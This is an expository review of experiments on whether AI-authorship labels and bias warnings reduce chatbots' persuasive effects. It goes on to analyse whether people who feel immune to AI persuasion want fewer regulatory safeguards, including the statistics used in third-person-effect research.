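In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether such labels make messages less persuasive, using a sample of 1,601 Americans in July 2024. They had GPT-4o write four messages, each supporting a policy on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes, or the liability of social media platforms. They chose little-discussed policies so that people would be open to persuasion. They told the model to rely on evidence and expert endorsement, and corrected its factual errors by hand.

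Each participant rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message about it, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that the message came from an expert AI model, that it came from a human policy expert, or nothing about its author. The text was identical in all three conditions.

Most participants believed the label they saw (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human label). Support rose by 9.74 points on average. Everyone read a message, so some of that rise might have happened without one, but this doesn't undermine the comparison between labels. Support rose 0.11 points more among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), and 1.04 points less than among those who saw the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The labels also had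 no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

The label may still have a small protective effect, since the first interval includes a reduction of up to 1.7 points, or about 18% of the shift. Because 31% of people who saw no label already thought that AI had written the message, the label created that belief in only about 64% of readers. If the label works only through that belief, learning that AI wrote the message could reduce a reader's shift by at most about 2.7 points.

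Gallegos and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the people who disbelieved their label. The gap between the AI and human labels widened to 1.82 points but was still not quite distinguishable from zero. However, the people who disbelieve one label may differ from those who disbelieve the other, so removing them can unbalance the groups. Older participants were the clearest exception to the overall result. Messages labeled as AI persuaded them about 3 points less than messages labeled as human.

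Both labels included the word "expert", and a plain "AI-generated" tag might have put more people off. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes three studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made health messages less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for it.

### When people are more open to AI

Other experiments found that people can be *more* receptive to a message when they think AI wrote it. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) ran four such experiments with just over 2,000 people in total. Participants read a message arguing against their own position, and the researchers attributed the same text to either an AI model or a human.

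| Subject | AI source | Human source |
|---|---|---|
| Universal healthcare | ChatGPT | Another participant |
| Universal healthcare | ChatGPT | An expert on the topic |
| Vaccination | Bard | A social media influencer |
| Gun control | PaLM 2 | An advocacy group |

In both healthcare experiments, participants rated ChatGPT as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them than the human source. The gap in perceived intent was larger when the human was an expert (5.26 for ChatGPT and 6.54 for the expert) than when the human was another participant (5.17 and 5.59). In the vaccination and gun control experiments, people were more receptive to the opposing view and more willing to share the message when they thought it came from AI. Those who read about gun control also felt slightly warmer toward people on the other side.

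Tormala's explanation, in Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025), is that we dismiss people who argue for the other side because we assume they are uninformed, biased and trying to win, and that we assume this less about AI. In terms of the persuasion knowledge model, the AI label makes a message look less like an attempt to persuade.

These results are compatible with the null result because the experiments tested different things. Lu and colleagues mainly measured openness to a message, and they describe their evidence on attitude change as preliminary. Someone can listen more willingly and still keep their opinion. All their messages also opposed the reader's view, whereas Gallegos and colleagues used policies on which few people had firm views, so their readers had less reason to dismiss a human author as an opponent. Lu and colleagues also compared AI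 with sources it could easily outperform, such as an influencer or an advocacy group. None of their four comparisons was with an unlabelled message, so they don't show that adding an AI label makes people more open than no label would.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that people were more easily persuaded when they thought they were talking to AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Tomaino and S. Jung told some of them that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's initial position. People who thought they were talking to AI also argued less. They expressed less disagreement, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

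Tomaino thinks people argue less with AI because they see little chance of changing its mind. Many participants in pilot studies described an AI's position as hard-coded, or said that it couldn't really hold an opinion. Arguing matters because each reply makes people think of another reason for what they already believe. Two further experiments support this account. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank.

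The advantage also disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer. That could explain the null result of Gallegos and colleagues, whose participants only read. Someone reading about college athletes can't argue with the author, so it makes no difference whether the author seems open to persuasion.

It doesn't explain every null result, though. Participants in the experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues could argue back, yet it made no significant difference whether the chatbot claimed to be human. In a study by Ballot and colleagues, described in the health misinformation review, 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, and it fell further when they thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) likewise concludes that chatbots succeed despite people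 perceiving them as AI. The paper had given good reasons to expect that this perception would help, including that people don't fear losing face when a machine corrects them.

The topic may explain some of this disagreement. Few people mind losing an argument about when to exercise, so they may argue only if it seems worth the effort. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory has more reason to argue, whoever the partner is, and may care more about whether the partner can be trusted. No experiment has yet varied both the topic and the label to test this.

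People who guess correctly that they are facing AI don't seem to resist it better either. In the debates reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), participants recognised an AI opponent about three times in four. Those who thought their opponent was AI had 37% higher odds of moving further toward its position than those who thought it was human. This is only a correlation, and the causation could run the other way if people took a strong performance as a sign of AI.

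### A warning that worked

A warning can reduce persuasion if it gives people a reason to distrust the AI on the subject being discussed. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1 with instructions to stay truthful, wrote three replies arguing for the economists' view.

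Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions:

- no information
- a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party's side of politics, which could bias its answers
- the same warning, plus facts linking Sam Altman, the head of the company behind ChatGPT, to the opposing party

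The last condition also included a photograph. Democrats saw Altman with Donald Trump and read about a $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund. Republicans saw Altman with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi and read about donations to Democrats. The facts and photographs were genuine.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The warning about training data alone reduced persuasion by 23% (9% to 35%). Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the strongest one.

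The true reduction may be larger than 28%. The researchers selected people who had just expressed a mistaken belief, and some of them would probably have agreed with it less when asked again, even without a conversation. If that accounted for 0.2 points of the change in each group, the conversation itself moved the unwarned group by 1.00 points and the warned group by 0.66, a 34% reduction. Either way, the chatbot kept most of its persuasive effect on participants who had just read that it leaned toward their political opponents.

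To find out how the warning worked, DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant argued more and which was more dismissive. People who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more. They did not become clearly more dismissive or put less effort into the conversation. This fits Tomaino's account, in which arguing back helps people keep their opinions. But DiGiuseppe and Robison did not randomly assign participants to argue, so the warning could have reduced persuasion mainly by lowering their trust.

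The warning also left more people with beliefs that economists consider false. A Democrat and a Republican could each read that the same model was biased against their party, then hear the same argument against rent control. Neither warning indicated whether the argument was sound. People can therefore resist persuasion without judging an argument well, and a chatbot's opponents could use similar warnings to protect a false belief.

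*Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (2026) found a related problem with corrections from an automated fact-checker. When participants learned that the system had low accuracy, they seemed to use this as an excuse to discredit corrections they disagreed with.

### What people learn from each notice

The source label showed readers who wrote a message. Participants who saw the political warnings learned which way the AI might lean and why, and that the bias ran against their own side. The general notice mentioned bias but not its direction. The table expresses each effect as a share of the average shift in opinion in the same experiment.

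| Notice | Estimated change in persuasion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| "Expert AI" label, compared with no label | +1% | −18% to +20% |
| General notice that AI may be biased | −2% | −17% to +12% |
| Training data favours the other party | −23% | −35% to −9% |
| The same, plus Altman's links to that party | −28% | −40% to −16% |

The first row comes from written messages and the others from conversations, so they are only roughly comparable. The notices within the second experiment can be compared much more reliably because the researchers assigned them at random. Both political warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general notice did, so mentioning bias was apparently not enough. The failed warnings about biased writing assistants fit this, since they also mentioned a bias without making it a matter of "us" and "them".

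The experiment can't show which part of the political warnings reduced persuasion, because each warning combined a direction for the bias, an explanation for it and a link to a disliked party. The general notice may also have reassured people, because it mentioned the effort to make AI balanced and called AI systems "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". A warning that a chatbot works for a landlords' association would be specific without being partisan. If it reduced persuasion about as much as the political warnings did, the direction of the bias would matter more than party loyalty.

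### Lower ratings, unchanged opinions

Labels often lower people's opinion of a message without making it less persuasive. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. For about half, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The sample was unusually representative because the researchers drew it from a panel recruited at random from British addresses rather than from volunteers on a survey website.

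The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. Support for the policy barely differed (0.022 points, well within chance). Wang and colleagues had no group that read nothing about basic income, so they couldn't tell whether the article persuaded anyone. Readers may have been persuaded despite distrusting the article, or the article may have had no persuasive effect for the label to reduce.

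The fall in perceived accuracy also depended on how familiar respondents were with AI. About half of respondents to the mid-2024 survey had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The label had a smaller effect on people who first read a short explanation of the technology. Gallegos and colleagues found no effect on perceived accuracy, perhaps because their participants, who came from an online survey platform, already knew AI well. Labels may therefore lower ratings less as AI becomes more common.

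Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found strong disapproval of AI in political campaigning. In early 2026 they asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue they cared about, then to imagine hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them. The description varied in whether a human or a chatbot would make contact, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. All answers were on seven-point scales:

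| Effect of using a chatbot instead of a human | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of the contact | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Perceived threat to one's freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 |

People also thought contact was less likely to do any good when it came from the chatbot. They were still as willing to talk to it as to a human, with the differences in the last row indistinguishable from zero. Nobody received an actual message, so the study cannot show whether disapproval would have protected them from persuasion. It suggests that a campaign could still get people to talk to a chatbot they disapprove of.

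Describing the contact as persuasive raised the perceived threat to freedom by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in Britain, three to five times as much as using a chatbot did. If reactance helps people resist persuasion, a notice about a message's purpose should help them more than a notice about who wrote it.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured ratings and opinions separately in an experiment with 24 people. Each participant wore a virtual reality headset and had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In one of the first two conversations and one of the last two, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size and had instructions to adapt its arguments. The researchers kept this secret until after the second conversation, then told participants that the chatbot could read these signals.

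Participants then rated the chatbot about 1.6 points less persuasive on a seven-point scale, but how far their opinions moved toward its position did not detectably change. One participant knew that the chatbot was using their body's signals but couldn't tell what it was doing with them.

Disclosure always came halfway through the session, because participants could not go back to being unaware. The drop might therefore reflect tiredness or boredom with the third and fourth conversations. Wei and colleagues found a sudden fall at the halfway point rather than a steady decline, which makes boredom less likely but doesn't rule it out. With 24 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in how far opinions moved.

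All three studies therefore offer, at best, suggestive evidence that ratings and opinions change separately. They can also change together, as they did with the strongest political warning, which lowered ratings of ChatGPT's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations and left people 0.22 standard deviations closer to their original belief.

### Relying on spotting AI

The evidence on images is the most encouraging for people who rely on spotting AI. Unlike an argument, a fake image becomes much less persuasive once people know that AI made it. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. In the second, a label that also warned that the image could mislead people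 reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

Relying on labels has drawbacks even with images. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, asked over 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union to judge true and false posts with AI-generated or human-made images. Labelling the AI images made people less likely to believe the claims that came with them, whether false or true. False claims with human-made images became more believable when other posts carried labels, apparently because people treated the absence of a label as a sign of honesty. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) describes the same risk for news, since platforms will inevitably miss some of what they mean to label.

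A person who checks every message for signs of AI could make the same mistake without labels. They might doubt an accurate summary because a chatbot wrote it, and read a misleading leaflet less critically because it came from a human campaigner.

Recognising that an argument came from AI seems to offer little protection against being persuaded by it. Someone who realises that a chatbot wrote an article on rent control will probably think less of the article, and may take that as proof that it didn't affect them. But the label experiment suggests that it would move them about as far as an unlabelled article. In a conversation, they might even resist less than usual if they see no point in arguing with a machine. They would learn more by asking which side the chatbot is arguing for, who set it up to do so and what the other side would reply, although the economics experiment shows that a person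 can use those questions to hold on to a mistake.

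## The argument that feeling immune weakens demand for safeguards

Someone who thinks no chatbot could sway them may see little reason to support a law against manipulative ones. If enough people think this way, the public may ask for too few *safeguards*, which are rules or technical measures to limit manipulative AI, such as a ban, a labelling duty or a restriction built into a model. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

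1. People feel immune to AI persuasion.
2. They are wrong about that.
3. People mainly want protection from what threatens themselves.
4. So people who feel immune want fewer safeguards than the risk warrants.

### Objections to each step

The argument applies even to people who think they are only less affected than others, as many do. They still have a reason to want protection, but if they underrate their own susceptibility at all, and the rest of the argument holds, they will want less protection than they would if they saw themselves accurately.

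People who feel immune may also be roughly right that AI doesn't sway them much in daily life, since eight weeks of using a covertly slanted chatbot barely changed opinions on basic income. The best reply is that safeguards also have to guard against more determined attempts at persuasion, such as a chatbot that a campaign has paid for.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people mainly want protection for themselves. Many adults support age limits on alcohol that will never apply to them. Faber and Shah found that people thought gambling advertisements affected others much more than themselves, and linked this belief to support for restrictions. Zhang (2023), in *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others*, surveyed 727 American adults about pornography, beer commercials and graphic violence. People who thought the material harmed other viewers were more likely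 to support censoring it. Perceived harm to themselves made no clear difference once Zhang accounted for their other answers.

Zhang did find that the more the material offended people, the more they wanted to censor it, and that their own offense predicted their support for censorship better than their fears for others did. People can be offended by something without thinking it influences them, so someone who is sure that a manipulative chatbot would fail on them may still resent the company for trying. Similarly, in an experiment with 213 people, Naab, Naab and Brandmeier (2019), in *Corrective and restrictive actions*, found that the rudeness of a comment under a news post affected support for restrictions, while the comment's presumed influence did not.

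Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion goes too far. They imply at most that people who feel immune want fewer safeguards than they otherwise would. Whether that is fewer than the risk warrants depends on how much harm AI persuasion does and on the safeguards' drawbacks, including any limits on speech or useful tools. People might also overestimate the danger to others and ask for more safeguards than are warranted.

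### The opposite prediction

Research on the third-person effect suggests that people who feel immune could strongly support restrictions. In Davison's account of Iwo Jima, the white officers acted because they feared the leaflets' influence on their men.

Applied to AI, this means people who feel immune but think others are gullible will support restrictions to protect them. Feeling immune may even make people more comfortable supporting restrictions. In *Another Point of View*, a set of essays by Schmierbach, Andsager and colleagues (2023), McLeod describes the idea of a sophisticated censor who can resist harmful material while deciding whether others need protection from it.

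*Behind the third-person effect* reports that paternalistic attitudes were the strongest predictor of support for censorship. It also suggests why people with these attitudes might see others as gullible. People judged the influence on others by a simple rule, that more exposure means more influence, but thought about the influence on themselves in a more complicated way. Someone who applied that rule to chatbots would conclude that they are changing millions of minds because millions of people talk to them every day.

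Researchers have rarely explained *why* people who see others as easier to persuade than themselves should act on that belief, which weakens this prediction. In *Another Point of View*, Lyons and Sun call Davison's claim about behaviour a vague conjecture based on anecdotes. Someone who thinks other people are easily fooled might want to protect them, but might also want to educate them or not care.

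### How both can be true

The two predictions seem to conflict, but they can both be true of the same person. Suppose people rate a message's influence on others (O) and on themselves (S) from 1 to 7, and their support for restrictions follows this equation:

support = a + b(others) × O + b(self) × S

Here *a* is the support that doesn't depend on either rating, and each *b* is a weight, the amount support rises when its rating rises by one point. In an invented example, *a* is 0, the weight on others is 0.3 and the weight on self is 0.2.

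| Person | Influence on others (O) | Influence on self (S) | Gap (O − S) | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1.9 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |

B feels hard to influence but thinks other people are not. A has the same opinion of others as B but feels just as vulnerable as they are, and A's support for restrictions is 0.6 higher than B's, so feeling immune lowers B's support. C feels as hard to influence as B but thinks everyone else is too, and C's support is 0.9 lower than B's, so thinking others are gullible raises B's support.

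The argument about safeguards therefore requires only that the weight on self be above zero, even if people don't care mainly about themselves. If that weight were zero, A and B would support safeguards equally. If it were negative, feeling immune would go with more support, as a strict version of the third-person effect implies. Schmierbach suggests that a negative weight could arise because people who say that a medium affects them may be heavy users who don't want anyone to restrict it.

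Lower support for regulation isn't necessarily too low. In the same example, if the message influences everyone at level 4, someone who judged this correctly would score 2.0. B scores 1.9, because B's two mistakes almost cancel out. But if the message influences everyone at level 5, an accurate person would score 2.5, and B falls short by 0.6. The Princess Diana experiment looks more like the second case, since the students were roughly right about their classmates but underestimated the change in themselves. If Altay and Acerbi are right that people exaggerate others' gullibility, the first case may be closer for misinformation in general. Both calculations assume that an accurate person would want the right amount of regulation, which people could reasonably dispute.

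### Why the gap cannot settle the matter

Most researchers have tested the third-person effect by checking whether the gap between the two ratings, called a *difference score*, predicts support for restrictions. Feng's *Do Difference Scores Make a Difference on the Third-person Effect?* cites a count in which 57 of 73 articles did so.

In the example, A and C have the same difference score but very different levels of support, so a survey's result would depend on who took part. A larger gap goes with more support among people like B and C, but with less among people like A and B. With equal numbers of all three, support would average 1.9 among those with a gap and 1.75 among those without, which looks like weak evidence for the third-person effect. Yet the same equation determines support in every case, and feeling immune lowers it.

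This could be one reason past results conflict. Feng lists studies in which the gap predicted support for restricting pornography, rap music and advertising, and others in which it did not predict support for censoring pornography or coverage of the O. J. Simpson trial.

The algebra shows where the problem comes from. Using the gap as the only predictor means fitting this equation:

support = a + c × (O − S) = a + c × O − c × S

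The two weights have to be equal in size and opposite in sign, so if *c* is positive, the equation automatically treats feeling immune as raising support. A researcher who finds a positive *c* has therefore not tested whether feeling immune lowers support. In Feng's worked example from a real study, the two separate ratings explained 60% of the variation in the outcome, while the gap explained only 8%.

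Subtracting one rating from the other also makes the measure noisier, because it removes much of what the ratings have in common but none of their noise. Suppose 80% of the variation in each rating reflects real differences between people. If the two ratings vary equally and have a correlation of 0.6, only half of the variation in the gap reflects real differences.

*This unfavorable poll result for my candidate doesn't affect me but others* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 511 South Korean voters to read that their preferred candidate was ahead or behind in a poll. Those who read that their candidate was ahead rated the article as more influential on themselves (4.61 against 3.44 on a scale from 0 to 10) and on the public (6.07 against 5.41). But the gap between their two ratings was smaller, at about 1.5 points against 2.0. Looking only at the gap could mislead a researcher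 into expecting this group to be less worried about polls, even though they gave higher ratings for both kinds of influence. The experiment didn't measure support for restrictions, so it can't show which group would have wanted them more.

Some researchers use the *diamond model*, which restores the missing information by adding the sum of the two ratings as a second predictor. With the weights from the example, it would give the sum a weight of 0.25 and the gap a weight of 0.05. The positive weight on the gap means only that the rating for others has a larger weight than the rating for self, but it is easy to misread as support for the third-person effect. Feeling immune still lowers support, by 0.2 for each point the rating for self drops.

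Critics therefore want researchers to enter the two ratings separately. In *Is the Third-Person Effect Real?* (2016), Chung and Moon averaged results from 13 earlier studies with 6,414 participants and reanalysed data from another 692 people. They found that presumed influence on others predicted attitudes to censorship better than the gap did, and they criticised the statistical models in earlier work. Zhang writes that they proved separate entry to be the correct method, but the paper's summary makes a more modest claim. Schmierbach credits them with pointing out that the sum-and-difference model and the model with separate ratings are rearrangements of each other, so neither can fit the data better.

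That point is correct, but it means no data could favour one form over the other, so "proved" is too strong. Separate ratings are preferable because they show directly whether people who feel less influenced want fewer restrictions. Feng traces the criticism of difference scores to work on measurement in psychology and management that predates Chung and Moon.

Separate ratings still don't show causation. Lyons and Sun point out that people interested in politics may both see a larger gap and be more inclined to act. Researchers could get better evidence by varying the wording of a proposal. *Public policy for thee but not for me* reports that support for a policy depends on whether its justification refers to people in general or to "you". A rule could similarly be described as stopping chatbots from manipulating either "people" or "you". If feeling immune weakens demand, people who feel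 immune should support the rule less when it is described the second way.

### Testing for a second-person effect

The *second-person effect* is when support for restrictions is strongest among people who think a message affects both themselves and others. Researchers test for it in two ways that can give different answers. Riedl, Whipple and Wallace (2021), in *Antecedents of support for social media content moderation and platform regulation*, describe one that adds a person's rating of the effect on themselves to their rating of the effect on others. The example already shows a second-person effect by that test, because support rises with the sum and A scores highest.

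A stricter test asks whether the two beliefs reinforce each other. Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025), in *Support for deepfake regulation*, look for this with an *interaction term*, which multiplies the two ratings:

support = a + b(others) × O + b(self) × S + b(both) × O × S

Without the last term, raising O from 2 to 5 adds 0.9 to anyone's support. If the last term has a weight of 0.05, the same rise adds 1.2 for a person whose S is 2 and 1.65 for one whose S is 5. Fears for others then raise support more among people who also feel vulnerable.

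A negative weight on the last term would mean that fears for others affect support most among people who feel immune. Researchers therefore need to report the direction of an interaction as well as whether it is distinguishable from zero. If they find no interaction, feeling immune could still lower support, as it does for B in the original example. The test can also miss a real interaction when most people already strongly support regulation, because people who fear for both themselves and others can't register any extra support on the scale.

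### Support, priority and self-protection

People don't have to give anything up to support regulation in a survey, so they can back a ban on manipulative chatbots to protect others and still care much more about rents or hospitals. Suppose that how high a *priority* they give the ban depends more on their own exposure, with a weight of 0.4 on self and 0.1 on others. A would still score 2.5, but B would fall to 1.3, close to C's 1.0. B would then look like an ally of A in a survey of support, but a politician deciding what to spend time on would hear about the issue mainly from A.

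How much this matters depends on the kind of vote. In Switzerland, where Vogler and colleagues ran their survey, citizens can vote in referendums on proposed regulations. B might well vote for the ban there, because that vote would be only about the ban. In an ordinary election, the ban is one issue among many, and B's support for it may never affect B's vote.

Asking people what they *would* do only partly solves the problem. Early studies often asked whether respondents would contact a political representative to call for restrictions. In *Another Point of View*, Andsager suspects that many of the positive results came from people giving answers that looked good, or from the survey giving them the idea.

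Feeling immune probably matters most for the steps people take to protect themselves, such as turning on a warning, checking who runs a chatbot or looking up the other side of an argument. Concern for others gives people little reason to take these steps. Someone like B could support a law requiring every chatbot to offer a warning about persuasion, then leave the warning switched off because they think only other people need it.

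## What surveys and experiments show about support for regulation

Felt immunity weakens demand for safeguards only if people are more likely to support regulation when they think they themselves can be influenced. Most surveys that estimate this relationship find it close to zero. But those surveys covered deepfakes, misinformation or older media, not chatbots that argue with people.

### Fear for oneself and fear for others

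The most relevant survey is by Vogler and colleagues, who questioned 1,361 residents of Switzerland in September 2023. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average agreement was 3.53 with the statement that deepfakes influence their own opinion and 4.70 with the statement that deepfakes influence the opinion of the Swiss population (*d* = 0.77). Participants also rated four statements about regulation: that deepfakes should be banned, that the participant would support a law to ban them, that the government should regulate them, and that internet companies should regulate them. Average support across the four was 5.10.

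Each extra point of presumed influence on others was associated with 0.07 points more support (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). Each extra point of presumed influence on self was associated with 0.04 points less support (−0.09 to 0.01 for the coefficient). This negative association could be due to chance, but the interval includes almost no positive values. Even if the coefficient were at the upper limit of 0.01, someone who rated the influence on themselves at 1 when it was actually 7 would support regulation only 0.06 points less than if they had rated it correctly.

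Beliefs about harm to the country mattered much more. An extra point of perceived risk to the media went with 0.33 points more support, and an extra point of perceived risk to the economy with 0.26. For perceived risk to oneself, such as appearing in someone's fake video, the figure was 0.07. Perceived risk to politics had no separate association with support. Vogler and colleagues suggest that people may doubt that politicians can fix a problem in politics. Another possible explanation is that people who worry about politics also worry about the media and the economy, so their support is counted under those worries instead.

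The weight on presumed influence on others is probably too low because the analysis held these perceived risks constant. People who thought deepfakes influenced others more also saw larger risks, by 0.31 points for the media and 0.37 for the economy. If presuming more influence on others makes people see larger risks, its full weight is about 0.07 + 0.31 × 0.33 + 0.37 × 0.26 = 0.27, nearly four times the published figure. The same calculation leaves the weight on presumed influence on self at about −0.04. Feeling influenced might also make people see more risk to themselves, but this would add little because that risk has a weight of only 0.07.

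Surveys about other media give similar results. In 2019, Riedl and colleagues asked 1,022 American internet users about social media content and whether platforms should screen or prohibit some of it. Zhang asked about censoring three kinds of material. The table shows the difference in support, in points, associated with a one-point increase in presumed influence or harm, with both measured on the same scale.

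| Survey | Material | Scale | Weight on self | Weight on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogler and colleagues | Deepfakes | 1 to 7 | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| Riedl and colleagues | Social media content | 1 to 10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Zhang | Pornography | 1 to 7 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Zhang | Beer commercials | 1 to 7 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Zhang | Graphic violence | 1 to 7 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

All five weights on perceived influence on others are distinguishable from zero, unlike the five on perceived influence on self. Four of the weights on self are positive, as the argument requires, but they are small. At the largest of these, underrating the influence on oneself by two points would lower support for censorship by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

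The true weights could be larger. Vogler and colleagues measured each kind of influence with a single question, and noise in the answers tends to pull weights toward zero. In Zhang's survey, people who saw more harm to themselves usually also saw more harm to others (correlations of 0.74 to 0.78), which makes the effects of the two perceptions hard to separate. Schmierbach suggests that people who admit to being affected are often heavy users. If so, their dislike of restrictions could hide a positive effect of feeling vulnerable on support for regulation, and no survey of this kind can rule that out.

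The weight on influence on self in the social media survey might instead be too high, because that rating combined questions about how much the content influences, angers and upsets you. Someone who is often furious at the content but never changes their mind would score high. Such feelings were strongly linked to support in Zhang's survey, where each extra point of offence to oneself went with 0.51 to 0.67 points more support, roughly two to six times the weight on harm to others. The disapproval of campaign chatbots that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found could therefore raise support for rules even among people who feel immune.

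The kind of rule may also matter. Chung and Wihbey (2024), in *Social media regulation, third-person effect, and public views*, used surveys from the United States, Britain, South Korea and Mexico and found that presumed influence on self and on others both helped predict support, but played different roles for government regulation and platform moderation. The Swiss measure averaged the two kinds of rule, so it could have missed such a difference.

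Riedl and colleagues asked separately about support for government regulation. Respondents' ratings of how much good platforms had done for them and for society did not predict that support. These ratings don't measure whether people think social media sways their opinions, so the result is not evidence about felt immunity either way.

### When people fear for both

Feeling vulnerable has almost no association with support for regulation on average, but it might still matter for people who also fear for others. In 2019, Baek, Kang and Kim reported such a pattern, called a second-person effect, for rules against fake news. Vogler and colleagues applied the same test to deepfakes and estimated the interaction between fear for oneself and fear for others at 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.00 to 0.05), not quite distinguishable from zero. Zhang found no interactions in nine tests.

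The Swiss result depends on how the researchers weighted their sample. Only 36% of participants were men, and young women were especially overrepresented, so the main analysis gave more weight to underrepresented groups. Without this correction, the interaction was 0.03, barely distinguishable from zero. The weight on self was then −0.06, also distinguishable from zero, but with the opposite sign to the one that would support the argument.

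In an unplanned analysis, Vogler and colleagues then looked at women and men separately. The interaction was 0.05 among women (0.01 to 0.08) and about zero among men. They suggest that the threat may feel more personal to women because deepfake pornography mostly targets them. Women did see more risk to themselves (4.22, against 3.88 for men). But the interaction was based on questions about influence on *opinions*, and its difference between women and men was only just distinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.043). Researchers who compare groups after seeing their main results will sometimes find a difference by chance.

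The pattern among women is also odd. According to the published weights, a woman who answered 7 to both questions would support regulation about 0.35 points more than a woman with average answers, and so would a woman who answered 1 to both, meaning she thought deepfakes influence nobody. Vogler and colleagues noticed the high support among women with low ratings and called the pattern less clear-cut. Fear for oneself and others does not readily explain it.

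*When it affects me* (2026) found a clearer interaction in a survey of 400 South Korean social media users from August 2020. Participants rated the influence of COVID-19 misinformation on themselves and on others, and their support for regulating it, all from 1 to 5. Among people who rated the influence on themselves high (one standard deviation above average), each extra point of presumed influence on others went with 0.48 points more support for regulation. The figure was 0.30 among people with an average rating for themselves, and 0.11 among those with a low rating, which could have been due to chance. The paper concludes that concern for others leads people to support regulation only when they also feel affected.

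That seems to support the argument about felt immunity, but the same equation gives a different answer when we ask what feeling affected does. The weight on self was −0.78, and the interaction added 0.17 for each point of presumed influence on others:

weight on self = −0.78 + 0.17 × O

At the average rating for others (3.48), the weight on presumed influence on self is about −0.19, so for a typical respondent, feeling more influenced went with less support for regulation. The weight becomes positive only when the rating for others is above about 4.6 out of 5, and few people gave ratings that high. Overall, presumed influence on self had almost no correlation with support (−0.07).

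One possible reason is that people who find a claim about COVID-19 persuasive don't think of it as misinformation that should be banned. Similarly, someone convinced by a chatbot about rent control may think the chatbot was right and see no reason to restrict it. If that happens often, people who admit that AI has changed their mind could be among the least interested in regulation.

### Teaching people instead of regulating

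Two surveys fit the argument better. Both used the gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others.

Jang and Kim (2018) surveyed 1,299 Americans for *Third person effects of fake news*. Those who saw a larger gap between the influence of fake news on others and on themselves were less likely to support regulating it and more likely to support teaching media literacy. PsyPost quotes Jang's explanation that people may not want to lose some of their own freedom of speech because others are vulnerable, and may think it makes more sense to educate those who need it.

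Because this is a difference score, either rating could explain the result. If people who thought fake news influenced others more also wanted more regulation, as in the surveys above, then people who thought they were more influenced themselves must have wanted more regulation too, and this second link must have been stronger if the two ratings varied equally. That would be good evidence that feeling immune weakens demand for regulation. Jang's explanation instead implies that seeing others as gullible made people want less regulation.

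The other survey, *I see a double-edged sword* (2025), asked 1,004 Americans about ChatGPT, and they thought they could use it more critically, ethically and efficiently than other people. The more superior they felt, the less they supported government regulation of ChatGPT and the more they supported teaching people to use it. The gap between how they rated themselves and how they rated others depended on how much they thought they knew about ChatGPT, not on how much they actually knew.

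This is probably the best evidence that overconfidence about AI lowers demand for regulation. People who think others use ChatGPT badly would probably want more rules, if anything, so the lower support more likely comes from people's high opinion of themselves. But people can think they are good at using a chatbot without thinking they are immune to its arguments. They may also like ChatGPT and not want the government to interfere with it. Riedl and colleagues found that frequent users of social media were less supportive of regulating the platforms, whatever they thought of the platforms' effects.

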